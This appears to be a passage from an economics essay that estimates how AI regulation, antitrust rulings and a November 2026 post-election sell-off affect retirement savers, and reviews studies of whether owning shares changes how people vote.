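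Even with the right date, other news can distort the estimate. Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2025) reports that selling increased on the afternoon of 16 April after Jerome Powell, the head of the Federal Reserve, spoke about tariffs. An analyst cited in RTHK's *Nasdaq ends down 3.1% on Nvidia drop, economic angst* (2025) thought that Powell had turned a moderately bad day into a dramatic slide. Subtracting the market's fall should remove Powell's effect, but it also removes part of the restriction's effect, because Nvidia is a large part of the index and the restriction also hurt other chipmakers, such as AMD, which lost 7.3%. After-hours trading gives a rough check. Nvidia's shares had already fallen about 6% the evening before Powell spoke, so the restriction probably explains more than the 2.5% fall that remains after the subtraction.

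Elections are harder still, since they change expectations about many policies at once, which is one difficulty with the sell-off of November 2026.

### Limits on what firms can sell

Nvidia was worth about $2.7 trillion before the announcement, so a fall of between 2.5% and 6% was a loss of roughly $70–165 billion, at least twelve times the charge. The charge was a one-off cost, but investors evidently expected a lasting loss of Chinese sales and perhaps saw a sign of further limits. Nvidia ended up with a smaller charge of $4.5 billion and could not ship another $2.5 billion of H20 chips, but its revenue for the quarter still rose 69% on the year before, to $44.1 billion.

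Nvidia makes up 7.5% of the index, so the near-retiree holds about $18,100 of its shares and would lose between $450 and $1,100 from a fall of that size. The market-wide drop on 16 April would have cost the same account about $5,300.

One company's share price on one day is weak evidence. In *Securing Technological Leadership*, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) studied 250 occasions on which the Commerce Department added a Chinese customer of an American firm to one of its export control lists. They estimated each firm's usual relation to the market from days 150 to 50 before the announcement, then added up departures from it (abnormal returns) from ten days before the announcement to twenty days after. The 156 affected suppliers lost 2.5% on average, or $857 million each and about $130 billion in total. Their shares did not fall significantly in the ten days before the announcements,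 so leaks do not seem to have distorted the result. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, a study of the same kind of restriction, found that American suppliers' shares fell 2.93% and Chinese suppliers' shares rose 3.48%.

Along with the falls in share prices, the affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6% compared with similar firms. A legislator could not, therefore, cite this case as one in which lower share prices merely moved money from shareholders to someone else.

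*Navigating Geoeconomic Risk* (Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli, 2025) examines how the same shocks affected American mutual funds. In its sample, the affected shares fell 3.6%, mostly within five days. But funds that held any of these shares had only 2.3% of their money in them on average, which implies a direct loss of about 0.08%, or about $200 on the near-retiree's $241,200. Passive funds did worse than active ones with the same exposure, because they kept the affected shares while active managers sold. So the default funds that hold most workers' savings offer the least protection from such a shock, though the loss is small.

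The fall in share prices may not last. Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli report in a newer summary of their study that the suppliers' share prices later recovered, which is consistent with either a temporary wave of selling or a higher required return. A saver who stayed in a default fund would then regain some or all of the loss. Politicians, however, have to deal with the headlines on the first day, and a study that measures price changes over only a few days would count an overreaction as part of the rule's cost.

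### Antitrust rulings and break-ups

Share prices can reveal what investors feared as well as what happened. On 2 September 2025 the federal judge Amit Mehta ruled on the remedies in the government's search monopoly case against Google. He barred exclusive distribution deals and ordered the company to share some search data with competitors, but refused to make it sell its Chrome browser, as Kahn and Oreskovic (2025) describe in *Judge rules Google must share some search data*. Google's parent, Alphabet, had lost the case and now faced new restrictions. Its shares closed 9.1% higher the next day, a gain of $234 billion according to Wealth Professional's *Billions gained as Google dodges the Chrome sell-off*. (The Financial Express, using Reuters, puts it at about $210 billion.)

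An analyst quoted by BNN Bloomberg (2025) explained that the ruling had removed a "legal overhang". Investors had already marked the shares down for the chance of something worse:

price before the ruling = p × value if the worst happens + (1 − p) × value if it does not

If investors put the chance of a break-up at one in four, a jump of 9.1% implies that they expected a break-up to cut Alphabet's value by a third. If they put it at one in two, the implied cut is 17%. We can't work out which is right from the price move alone. A third would be a large loss from giving up a browser, so investors probably feared other penalties too, such as a ban on paying Apple to feature Google's search engine. Apple kept those payments, and its shares rose 3.8%. Analysts cited by Lichtenberg (2025) attributed Alphabet's rally more to the success of its AI competitors, which the judge had also considered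 in the ruling.

Two months later, on 18 November 2025, another federal judge, James Boasberg, rejected the Federal Trade Commission's attempt to make Meta give up Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta's shares ended the day less than 1% lower in a falling market. The ruling most likely had so little effect because investors had expected Meta to win, so the small change is not evidence that they thought losing Instagram would cost Meta nothing.

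The timing of antitrust news matters in Europe as well. *The Wealth Effects of the Abuse of Dominance Enforcement* (Ocepek, 2026) examined EU cases from 1990 to 2014 and found that only the European Commission's decisions, not the later court rulings, moved share prices substantially. A politician worried about savers would therefore expect any harm to their savings when the authority acts, and could ignore most of the years of appeals.

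A break-up does not necessarily make shareholders poorer. They normally receive shares in the separated businesses, or the company receives the sale price, so their gain or loss is the difference between the value of the group and the total value of its parts. Suppose two businesses would be worth $1,000 billion and $500 billion on their own. Combining them adds $200 billion through shared data and power over customers. But investors mark the group down by $100 billion because its managers waste money or because they can't tell from the accounts which part is doing well. The group trades at $1,600 billion, so a break-up into parts worth $1,500 billion costs shareholders about 6%. If the markdown were $250 billion, the group would trade at $1,450 billion and a break-up would gain them about 3%.

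If Alphabet lost value in a break-up, an index fund would recover some of the loss through the competitors it also holds. Suppose Alphabet is 5% of the near-retiree's US stocks, or about $12,000. The September ruling would then have added about $1,100 to that holding. A break-up that destroyed a third of Alphabet's value would cost $4,000 before any gains in other holdings, which is less than half of an ordinary month's movement.

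### Safety and disclosure rules

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.00004% of the value of a company like Alphabet at the time. The S&P 500 and the technology-heavy Nasdaq both closed slightly higher the day Newsom signed the law. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the most directly affected developers, had no listed shares. Even with perfect data, an event study, which measures how share prices move around an announcement, could not detect the effect of such a small penalty.

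The EU's AI Act is a much broader law. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), an International Monetary Fund working paper, looks at share prices around the Commission's proposal of the Act in April 2021. Firms that combined a large EU presence with rapid hiring for AI earned higher returns than others when the proposal appeared, and the effect was stronger for high-risk uses of AI, which the Act regulates most heavily. The paper's explanation is that experience with EU regulation became more valuable because it helps a firm cope with the new rules better than its rivals. Size and lobbying do not account for the result.

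This evidence separates winners from losers but doesn't show whether AI firms as a whole gained or lost. It still counts against Lee's claim that regulation mechanically reduces savings, since an index fund holds the winners too. The study dates from before the AI boom, when much less of the market's value depended on AI, so a similar proposal today might move share prices more in either direction.

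The White House accord of 29 September 2026 was a set of voluntary commitments by large AI companies. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as an invitation to the companies to press ahead and police themselves. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them. Robles's report and Compton's (2026), *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, both appeared that evening, after the stock market had closed, so the first full trading day after the news was 30 September.

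On that day the S&P 500 fell 0.3% and the Nasdaq rose 0.2%. ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 9/30/2026* (2026) and Culp's *Trading Day* (2026) both attribute the moves to strong economic data and high bond yields. Starting the window a day earlier, in case the terms had leaked, would not isolate the accord's effect. The S&P 500 fell 0.17% on the 29th, but Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower amid AI safety concerns, poor economic data* (2026) links that day's trading to a leaked Anthropic prospectus that warned of existential risk and to OpenAI's reported decision to shelve a model. It is also unclear which way the accord should have moved prices, since investors may have been relieved that the government asked for so little.

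If the accord had caused the entire fall on 30 September, it would have cost the near-retiree about $600. The index then rose 2.2% over the next four trading days, based on closing levels in ABC News and Xinhua, a gain of about $5,300 for the same account. A few days before the accord, Microsoft's shares rose 3.7% in a day after the company showed new features for its Copilot app (The Straits Times, *Wall Street ends higher as investors buy AI stocks; Microsoft rallies*, 2026).

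Rules like these might affect prices too gradually for a window of a few days to capture. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market* (2026) tests for gradual effects by examining whether investors require a different return from shares that are sensitive to news about AI risks. It uses 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles on these risks from 2016 to 2025 and finds clear differences between four types of AI risk. News about the AI Act, American executive orders, state laws and companies' voluntary commitments produced some of the peaks in coverage. However, a slow change in required returns would be hard to blame on any one vote, so it is less of a threat to the politicians who cast it.

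### Light rules and real slowdowns

Sceptics of the second link have the stronger case when it comes to the rules that governments have actually passed. Publishing a safety framework, reporting incidents and paying outside auditors all belong in the upper rows of the table. These duties are likely to cost each company far less than $1 billion a year, and even if all ten companies had to pay that much, the near-retiree would lose only $460. A senator who votes against a disclosure law, citing the harm to constituents' 401(k) accounts, is either overestimating the loss or using the accounts as an excuse.

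Defenders can answer that investors also price in what might come next. If a disclosure law added 5 percentage points to investors' estimate of the chance of a lasting cut in growth from 15% to 10%, share prices would fall by about 1.4% on the day. The near-retiree would lose nearly $1,400, even though the law costs almost nothing to obey. This is possible, but share prices should then react to light rules, and so far there is little sign that they do.

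Their case is much stronger for an enforced slowdown. When 70% of a company's value depends on growth, a rule that holds back growth for years threatens far more of that value than any fine could. No government has imposed such a rule on AI, so no event study can measure its effect. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) provides some indirect evidence from 29 releases of leading AI models. In the three trading days around a release, the shares most sensitive to AI beat the least sensitive by about 1.1 percentage points, after the simplest adjustment for market movements. These releases come about once a month, so a year without any could erase a noticeable part of AI-linked stocks' lead, although a delay would postpone many of those gains rather than destroy them. Savers in an index fund would also lose less than the gap suggests, because the fund holds both groups of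 shares.

New models can also lower the price of AI-linked stocks. One of the dates in the study is 27 January 2025, when American investors noticed a cheap and capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Nvidia fell 17% that day, more than twice its fall after the export restriction. At Nvidia's 2026 weight, a 17% fall would cost the near-retiree about $3,100.

A slowdown would also affect some AI-linked companies differently from others. A limit on building data centres would reduce Nvidia's chip sales but save money for the companies that buy the chips. If Amazon and its rivals are spending hundreds of billions of dollars partly to avoid falling behind one another, a limit that bound them all might raise their profits for several years. The loss would come later, if the AI services that investors are counting on never arrived. The 28% figure therefore fits a rule that permanently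 reduced what companies can earn from AI. A six-month pause, after which companies caught up, would be closer to the rows showing losses of a few hundred dollars.

All of these estimates leave out the losses a rule might prevent. Suppose a serious AI accident, or a scandal that destroyed customers' trust, would cut AI-linked share prices by 30%, and a safety rule lowered the chance of such an event from 5% to 4%. The rule would then add 0.3% to the value of the shares. That gain would be about ten times a one-off cost of $1 billion, but it would not cover a cost of $1 billion every year. The chances are guesses, but other industries have had such accidents. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 Max, regulators grounded the aircraft in 2019, and the crisis cost the company around $20 billion.

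An accident at one AI developer would probably hurt the share prices of the others too, so no company has a strong enough reason to prevent one by itself. A company that hopes to get ahead of its rivals may well oppose a common safety rule that slows it down. A saver who owns shares in all of them through an index fund bears the whole industry's losses from an accident, and so could gain from the same rule.

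## Whether savers vote according to their portfolios

A rule that lowers the price of AI-linked stocks loses a politician votes only if savers notice the loss, blame the rule and care enough to change how they vote. The near-retiree's account moves by thousands of dollars in an ordinary month, so the account statement alone would seldom show how much a rule had cost. Savers would have to learn that from the news or the politician's opponents. The best available studies test the more basic question of whether owning shares changes people's politics at all.

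Long before the AI boom, American conservatives expected owning shares to affect how people vote. Supporters of the "investor class" theory argued that workers who bought shares would come to favour lower taxes on investment and less government interference. *How do Markets Shape Preferences?* (Margalit and Shayo, 2017) describes the theory's part in the debate over President George W. Bush's plan to let workers invest some of their Social Security contributions. The activist Grover Norquist thought the new accounts would give the Republicans a permanent majority, but the plan collapsed and his prediction was never tested.

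A survey from the period found that 66% of investors wanted a lower capital gains tax, compared with 46% of other people. But people who trust markets are more likely to buy shares, and investors tend to be richer. To isolate the effect of owning shares, researchers need to study people who received them for reasons unrelated to their politics.

### Giving people shares

Shortly before Israel's March 2015 election, Jha and Shayo (*Valuing Peace*, 2018; published in *Econometrica* in 2019) randomly assigned 1,036 Jewish Israeli voters to receive shares, or vouchers to buy them, worth about $50 or $100. A control group of 309 received nothing. Most of the shares were in Israeli or Palestinian banks, telephone companies and market indices. Each week participants could trade up to a tenth of their holding, and they lost that tenth if they made no decision. The researchers asked the political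 questions in separate, anonymous surveys. When they asked participants what the study might be for, only one mentioned the elections.

Among the voters assigned shares or vouchers, 30.9% voted for parties of the left, which wanted to restart peace talks with the Palestinians, compared with 24.8% of the control group. The right won 31.2% of their votes and 35.8% of the control group's. After adjustment for past votes and personal characteristics, the left's gain was 5.9 percentage points and unlikely to be chance (p = 0.011). The right's loss of 4.4 points was less certain (p = 0.066). These are large effects for such small sums. The researchers had recruited extra centrist voters, who change sides most easily, but weighting the sample to match the electorate changes the results only modestly, reducing the left's gain to 4.3 points and increasing the right's loss to 5.1.

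A second experiment, in England, dealt with economic policy, which is closer to the question of AI rules. For *How Markets Shape Values and Political Preferences* (2021), Margalit and Shayo recruited about 2,700 adults, most of whom had never invested in shares. They gave 1,560 of them £50 each to divide among the shares of three companies, and these participants made a new decision every week for six weeks in the summer of 2016. Another 311 traded shares with pretend money, 312 put real money into assets that followed the ratings of American baseball teams, and the other 520 invested nothing.

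The people who traded real shares moved to the right in their views on inequality, merit and luck. *How financial markets shape social values and political views*, the researchers' summary on VoxEU, puts the shift at 11–14% of the gap between Labour and Conservative voters. Across all the investing groups combined, most of the effect remained a year later. The 2017 draft also reports that the share traders became less supportive of four measures, including a tax on financial transactions and limits on pay in finance. That shift was only weakly significant, and none of the measures resembles a product safety rule.

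The clearest result was that the share traders were about 7.5 percentage points more likely than the control group to support letting people invest their National Insurance contributions, which fund the British state pension, in the stock market. But support fell in both groups during the experiment, when Britain voted to leave the European Union and markets swung sharply. It dropped from 33.7% to 24.2% in the control group and from 35.5% to 31.7% among the traders. Trading seems to have limited how much confidence people lost in shares during a bad period, rather than made them more confident.

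Neither experiment lasted more than seven weeks. Kaustia, Knüpfer and Torstila (2013), in *Stock Ownership and Political Behavior*, studied a change in Finland that left people holding shares for years. Finns used to get a telephone line by buying a certificate in a local customer-owned company. In the late 1990s three of these 17 companies became listed corporations, and their customers' certificates turned into shares. About 120,000 people with no listed shares became shareholders this way. They did not choose shares as an investment, and the conversion did not make them richer on paper. In that respect they resembled workers whose employer enrols them in a 401(k) more than the participants in either experiment did.

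*Stock Ownership and Political Behavior* compares how about 2,300 postcode areas voted in 1995 and 2003. A 10% increase in the rate of share ownership raised the vote share of the main right-of-centre party by 1.3–3.1%. These are relative changes. On the most cautious estimate, the conversions raised the party's vote share by 7.8%, which is about 1.7 percentage points where the party averages 22%. The published version (2016) gives an increase of 1.7–2.7 percentage points.

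Because the data describe areas, they can't show that the new shareholders changed their votes. The areas where companies converted were more urban and prosperous than the rest of Finland. The researchers matched them with areas that had similar voting records and trends before the conversions, but something other than the conversions may still have caused their shift to the right.

### Money or attention

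If voters were protecting their portfolios, the effect of owning shares would grow with the amount at stake and disappear once they had sold. In Israel, about a third of the participants had to sell before election day, but their votes shifted at least as much as those of people who still held shares, and an endowment of $50 had almost as much effect as one of $100. In England, the effect was much the same whether a participant's investments had gone up or down. In Finland, a typical new shareholder stood to gain only about 60 cents a year from a tax cut of one percentage point. Kaustia and colleagues think it more likely that the shares drew people's attention to the economy and led them to see political issues as investors.

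This is a problem for the exposure argument, which depends on savers voting to protect their money. In these studies, shares changed people's views even when the sum was trivial. But that also weakens the objection that most savers own too little AI-linked stock to care, since $50 was enough to change votes in Israel. None of the studies put anyone's life savings at risk, and a near-retiree who lost $29,000 might well vote out of self-interest even if someone who lost £10 would not.

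Two details do suggest that money matters. The English participants who traded with pretend money did not clearly change their views, although the difference between them and those who traded real shares could be due to chance. Israelis who had sold at a loss before the election were more likely to change their vote than those with unrealized losses. Savers in a target-date fund seldom sell before they retire, so most of their losses in a downturn would be unrealized.

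Shares also don't push people in the same direction on every issue. The English investors became less favourable to regulating markets, which fits the exposure argument. The Israelis moved towards parties that wanted to change the government's policy, while their views on economic questions moved slightly to the right, if at all. Jha and Shayo argue that following the market made the Israelis more aware of what continued conflict could cost the economy. Savers who thought an AI accident was the main danger to their shares could reason in the same way and support a safety rule.

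### Savers who never trade

The participants in both experiments had a strong reason to pay attention, because they had to make a decision every week and lost a tenth of their holding if they forgot. Even so, 28% of the English participants assigned to invest never made one. The Finns had no weekly task, but they received shares in their local telephone company.

A default 401(k) fund spares savers these decisions. Someone who has held one for 20 years may not know that it owns Nvidia. If owning shares changes votes by drawing attention to the market, a fund that requires no attention should change few votes. Consistent with this, the journalist Ramesh Ponnuru, cited in the 2017 draft, wrote in 2004 that people who owned individual shares were more conservative than people who owned only a 401(k). But this is weak evidence, because people who pick their own shares differ from default savers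 in many other ways. The Finnish study could not test this because Finland had no personal retirement accounts at the time. Kaustia and colleagues suggest only that individually managed pensions may make voters more aware of the stock market.

Savers who ignore their accounts can still hear about a crash on the news. Margalit and Shayo describe a 2006 study by Jason Barabas, which found that American support for investing Social Security money in shares rose and fell with the stock market, and reacted more strongly to falls. Yet when pollsters asked people whether a weak market would make them less likely to support the idea, most said no. People may misjudge how much the market influences them, so a poll taken in calm conditions could understate their reaction to a loss.

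The experiments allow a rough estimate of how much stock ownership could matter nationally. Gallup finds that 58% of adults own stock. If owning it made them 5 percentage points less likely to support a restraint on AI, national support would be 2.9 points lower than if nobody owned any. Five points is about the size of the Israeli effect and probably too high for passive savers. A 2.9-point drop could decide a close contest, but it would not turn a large majority into a minority. Opinion polls already reflect any such effect, because their respondents include stockholders.

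### Opinion on slowing AI

Polls in 2026 showed majorities in favour of restraint. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), based on a survey of 2,140 adults in late September, reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and only 8% too slowly. A CNBC survey found 52% in favour of pausing advanced AI until Congress sets safety rules. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 2026) reports that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The public seems fairly open to an enforced slowdown, which is the kind of measure most likely to hurt savers.

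If savings shaped these opinions, stock owners should be less worried about AI than other people. No published breakdown of the three polls by stock ownership appears to exist. AP-NORC's summary divides the answers by party (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said "too fast") but not by income or age either. The overall figure does set some limits:

64% = 58% × share of stock owners who say "too fast" + 42% × share of other adults who say so

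If 75% of people without stocks said "too fast", then 56% of stock owners must have said it too. The owners' figure falls below half only if more than 83% of people without stocks said it. Most stock owners therefore probably agree with the majority. This calculation can't show what near-retirees with several hundred thousand dollars in their accounts think, because there are too few of them to change the total much.

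Polls like these also don't measure what people would give up. In the same AP-NORC survey, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. But Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that most also rated economic growth as highly important. People can want all of these until a politician makes them choose. Pollsters could learn more by asking half their respondents, picked at random, whether they support a pause, and asking the other half the same question after telling them that a pause might reduce their retirement savings by 5%. The difference in support between the two groups would measure how much an opponent of a pause could gain by bringing up retirement savings.

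Concern about job losses would compete with concern about savings in that debate. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he worried most about self-driving trucks taking jobs, including his own. He is only one person, but he belongs to the age group with the largest retirement balances.

It is also unclear which party savers or worried workers would vote against. Before the November elections, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Neither party was an obvious choice for savers who feared a slowdown in AI or for voters who wanted one.

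### Owners of the whole market

Savers who did vote according to their portfolios might still want governments to regulate AI. A fund that tracks the whole market owns AI companies, but it also owns insurers that might have to pay for AI accidents and banks that criminals can attack with AI tools. If an AI company saves money by neglecting safety and another company bears the cost, the fund gains on one holding and loses on the other. Investors who own the whole market can't escape such costs by selling one company and buying another, so they have a financial reason to support rules that reduce them. The corporate governance writers Robert Monks and Nell Minow called such investors *universal owners* in the 1990s, and *The Rise of Fiduciary Capitalism* (2000), by James Hawley and Andrew Williams, developed the idea.

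Some large funds ask for restraint. Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, a state fund that owns shares in thousands of companies, published its expectations on AI in 2023. It asked boards to take responsibility for how their companies use AI, be open about that use and manage the risks. It also supported comprehensive government regulation.

American union funds have taken the issue to shareholder votes. In 2024 the AFL-CIO Equity Index Funds, which invest for union pension plans, asked Apple to report on its use of AI and any ethical guidelines it had adopted. The proposal won 37.5% of the vote, with support from the Norwegian fund. A similar one at Netflix won 43.3%, a year after Hollywood writers and actors had gone on strike partly over AI. The union funds were therefore protecting their members' jobs as well as their pensions, which makes the votes imperfect evidence for universal-owner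 theory.

Both proposals asked for disclosure, which costs a company very little. They show that investors with large holdings in AI-linked stocks do not treat every demand on these companies as a threat to pensions, but not how the same investors would respond to a slowdown. Shareholder votes are also a weak tool, because they are usually only advisory and, at Alphabet and Meta, the founders' special shares carry most of the votes. A fund that wants all AI companies to be more careful has good reason to ask for a law instead, since a law would bind a company's competitors too.

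### When AI is a third of the portfolio

Universal-owner theory works best when no industry dominates the market. Whether it works for today's savers depends on how much the rest of their portfolio would gain from a rule:

gain = (1 − w) × rise in other stocks − w × fall in AI-linked stocks

Here w is the AI-linked share of the portfolio's stocks. The table shows how much the other stocks would have to rise for a saver to break even, for each of three price falls estimated earlier for different rules. The first column of results is for a market in which AI is one industry among many. The others use the three counts of AI-linked stock in the S&P 500.

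| Effect of the rule on AI-linked stocks | w = 10% | w = one third (seven technology companies) | w = 40% (ten largest companies) | w = 48% (broad newsletter count) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall of 0.5% (a permanent yearly cost) | 0.06% | 0.25% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Fall of 6.5% (a year's delay, never made up) | 0.7% | 3.3% | 4.3% | 6.0% |
| Fall of 28% (a lasting cut in growth) | 3.1% | 14% | 19% | 26% |

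With AI at 40% of the portfolio, the reply still holds for a light rule. Other companies would need to gain only about 0.3% to offset the loss, which is plausible if the rule prevented a lot of fraud or a few serious cyberattacks. The reply fails for a rule that causes a lasting cut in AI companies' growth, because no likely reduction in harm would make the rest of the market worth 19% more. Such a rule might well lower the value of other companies too, since many of them expect to profit from using AI.

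The risk of accidents slightly strengthens savers' financial case for regulation. In the earlier example, a safety rule lowers the chance of a disaster from 5% to 4%, and the disaster would cut AI-linked share prices by 30%. Suppose the disaster would also cut all other share prices by 10%. The rule is then worth 0.18% of the near-retiree's $241,200 in US stocks, or about $430, a third of it from companies outside AI. This almost covers the $460 that the near-retiree would lose if the rule cost each of the ten largest companies $1 billion a year. If the rule lowered the chance of a disaster by two percentage points instead of one, it would be worth nearly twice its cost.

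Job losses are different because, as Lee argues, they can raise the value of a share portfolio. A universal owner gains from them unless so many people lose their pay that sales fall at other companies. Savers themselves have to weigh the threat to their wages against their portfolios, and the result depends heavily on their age.

Suppose the 30-year-old worker earns $50,000 a year and expects to work for another 35 years. Discounted at 5% a year, those wages are worth about $820,000 today, so a permanent 10% pay cut would cost the worker $82,000. The worker has $4,300 in the ten largest companies and would lose about $1,200 of it if a rule permanently slowed AI companies' growth. The rule would be worth that loss if it lowered the chance of the pay cut by at least 1.5 percentage points.

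The near-retiree has much less pay left to protect. A 10% cut to an $80,000 salary over the last five years of work would cost about $35,000, while the same rule would take $27,400 from the retirement account. To be worth it, the rule would have to lower the chance of the pay cut by nearly 80 percentage points. On these figures, a young worker who weighed both wages and savings would support even a severe slowdown if it offered some protection for wages, while a well-off 60-year-old would want a rule that did not slow the growth of AI companies.

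## The sell-off after the November 2026 US elections

These estimates use hypothetical savers and rules, but the most direct test of the exposure argument so far came in November 2026, when an election changed what investors expected governments to do about AI. Share prices fell sharply two days after the vote, and President Trump told voters that they had shrunk their own retirement accounts.

### A vote against data centres

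On 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, which they will control from January 2027. AI mattered in the campaign mainly because of data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models. Many voters blame them for higher electricity bills and heavy water use. According to *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers* (Mollman, 2026), voters in ten states decided 41 ballot measures on data centres and backed some kind of restriction or ban in all but one. *Trump's right about your 401(k). But hey, Thanksgiving gas may be cheaper* (Averre, 2026) cites an October poll in which 72% of Americans, including 58% of Republicans, opposed new data centres in their own communities.

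Savers mostly did not use these votes to protect AI companies, but a local ban has almost no effect on their savings. If one county turns a data centre away, the developer can build in the next one, and Nvidia's share price barely changes, so a resident with $400,000 in a 401(k) can vote for the ban without a conflict of interest. Shareholders lose significant money only if many places adopt bans, and no single voter decides that.

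Texas alone accounts for 27% of planned US data-centre capacity, the bank Wells Fargo estimates. Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat, defeated the Republican governor, Greg Abbott, after promising a moratorium on new data-centre approvals until the state legislature passed protections for residents. Days before the vote, she promised to "stop the data center takeover" (Kearney and Crooks, 2026, *Texas data centers face uncertain future after Hinojosa wins governor's race*). The laws she wants would require developers to hire skilled union labour and give up non-disclosure agreements (Bickerton, 2026, *Texas hits brakes on data centers — and Elon Musk's plans*).

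Abbott had already moved partly in the same direction. According to the timeline in The Dispute Index's *Hinojosa's pause on new Texas data center approvals* (2026), he called Texas the epicentre of AI development in November 2025, then stopped new data centres from connecting to the state grid on 3 August 2026 and halted their permits on 21 September, pending audits. Hinojosa called this an election-year pause. If she was right, a Republican governor seeking re-election thought voters cared more about data centres than about AI share prices.

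A governor has less reason than a president to worry about savers, though. Only about a tenth of Americans live in Texas, so most of the people whose accounts would lose value under a Texas moratorium cannot vote against the governor who imposes it, while Texans would get all the relief on water and electricity. Savers' exposure to AI stocks should therefore constrain state governments less than it constrains Congress.

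Trump had tried to win votes with retirement savings before the election. The blogger Mr. Earth Rebirth (2026), in *Trump Told You to Check Your 401(k)*, recalls a rally at which he urged people to look up their balances before voting and took the credit for them. His party lost anyway, and Averre concludes that Americans cared more about the price of everyday goods than about Wall Street. This is weak evidence about losses, however. As Barabas found with Social Security, opinion reacts more strongly when the market falls, and most of these voters had gains to think about. (The Nasdaq was already more than 8% below its October peak, but after a long rise.)

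Mollman also describes a *Newsweek* analysis which found that members of Congress who supported data centres were more likely to lose their seats than those who opposed them. But Republicans are much more favourable to data centres than Democrats, and Republicans did badly across the country for other reasons too, so the comparison cannot show how many members lost their seats because of data centres.

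### Up on Wednesday, down on Thursday

Share prices rose on Wednesday 4 November, as the results became clear. NPR's *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (2026) attributes the rise to relief that control of Congress was settled. Oil fell about 8% the same day because investors hoped a Democratic Congress would push Trump to wind down the war with Iran.

On Thursday the Nasdaq fell 5.5%, the S&P 500 4.4% and the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies 3.4%, the worst day for all three since April 2025. NPR and other outlets mainly attributed the falls to investors' fear of a crackdown on AI and data centres by Democrats in Congress and the states. Reuters also cited worries that spending on AI would not pay off.

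The delay weakens this explanation. Investors knew on Wednesday who had won and what Hinojosa had promised, so Thursday's fall may have had another cause. Berkowitz (2026), in *Trump says voters should blame themselves for stock market rout*, calls the reaction unusually late.

Nvidia's shares fell a day before the index did. They lost 3.2% on Wednesday and 9.3% on Thursday, according to the Associated Press' *AI stocks halt their brutal, worldwide sell-off* (2026). Nvidia normally moves with the market, and the market rose on Wednesday, so Nvidia's abnormal return that day was worse than −3.2%, whatever its exact β. Investors may already have judged on Wednesday that the election was good for most companies and bad for the main supplier of AI chips. That makes the election a more likely cause of Thursday's fall than it would seem from the index alone.

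An event study of Thursday alone would miss almost all of this effect, because it would subtract the market's fall. If Nvidia's β is 2, its expected return that day was −8.8%, which leaves an abnormal return of only −0.5%. The same subtraction hid only part of the effect of the 2025 chip restriction.

High interest rates had been hurting AI companies that borrow to build, and critics had been calling their shares a bubble for months. But the yield on ten-year government bonds was falling that week, which normally supports share prices. By Thursday evening it was 4.84%, down from above 5.3% in October. Interest rates and doubts about valuations explain investors' nervousness better than they explain why prices fell that day. Because nervous investors can sell heavily on modest news, the size of the fall is also a poor measure of what the Democrats' policies would cost.

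If fear of regulation did cause the whole fall, investors changed their minds a great deal in one day. In the earlier example, a lasting cut in AI companies' growth from 15% to 10% lowers their value by 28%. For a 4.4% fall, investors would have to raise the chance of such a cut by about 16 percentage points. Dan Ives, a bullish technology investor whom Mollman quotes, complained that traders were behaving as if the election would end AI data centre construction.

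### Chipmakers and their customers

Some AI-linked companies lost much more than others. AMD and the memory-chip maker Micron each fell about 17% on Thursday, and an index of semiconductor companies fell 12%. The Magnificent Seven together lost about $1 trillion. If they make up a third of an index worth nearly $70 trillion, they lost about 4.4% of their value, the same percentage as that index. Nvidia accounts for almost half of the $1 trillion, so the other six lost about 3% on average.

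This is roughly what one would expect, since a limit on data centres hurts chipmakers but saves their customers money. A saver in an index fund owns shares in both, and lost much less than the headlines about chipmakers implied.

However, holdings outside the technology industry did not make up for the loss, because all 11 sectors of the S&P 500 fell on Thursday. If investors expected restrictions on data centres to help the rest of the economy, for example through cheaper electricity, the benefit was too small to show that day. This counts against the universal-owner theory, although small gains are hard to detect during a panic.

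### Trump's message to savers

Trump blamed the election the same day. Averre reports that he told Americans, "Your 401(k)s have, therefore, dropped." He added that it "wasn't Republicans, it was Dumocrats". That evening he wrote that the market had crashed because the Democrats "had a big Tuesday", and told voters, "you only have yourselves to blame!" Berkowitz notes that on Wednesday Trump had been quick to claim credit for the conditions behind the rally.

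Lee's senator dreads giving constituents this news. In this case an opponent delivered it, though no legislator had voted for anything. The election result alone set off the punishment that Lindblom described. To avoid such an attack, a politician would have to stay off the subject during the campaign, well before there is a bill to vote on.

Trump's version was also clumsy because it blamed savers for their own losses. Saying that the Democrats had deceived them would have been a better way to turn them against the party. Averre grants that Trump had a point about the cause of Thursday's fall, but notes that investors had been worried about AI spending long before the election.

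The near-retiree with $241,200 in US stocks lost about $10,600 that day, slightly more than the account gains or loses in an ordinary month. The 30-year-old worker lost about $475. A 60-year-old with the median account, $106,000, in the same kind of target-date fund lost about $1,700.

### What the Democrats did

Hinojosa kept her pledge on the day of the sell-off, telling CNN that Texas had to stop what it was doing until it had laws to protect residents, and that communities must be able to refuse data centres. But she said "I'm not ruling data centers out" and stressed that Texas had always been pro-business, according to MarketWatch's *What the governor-elect of Texas, at the epicenter of the AI trade* (2026).

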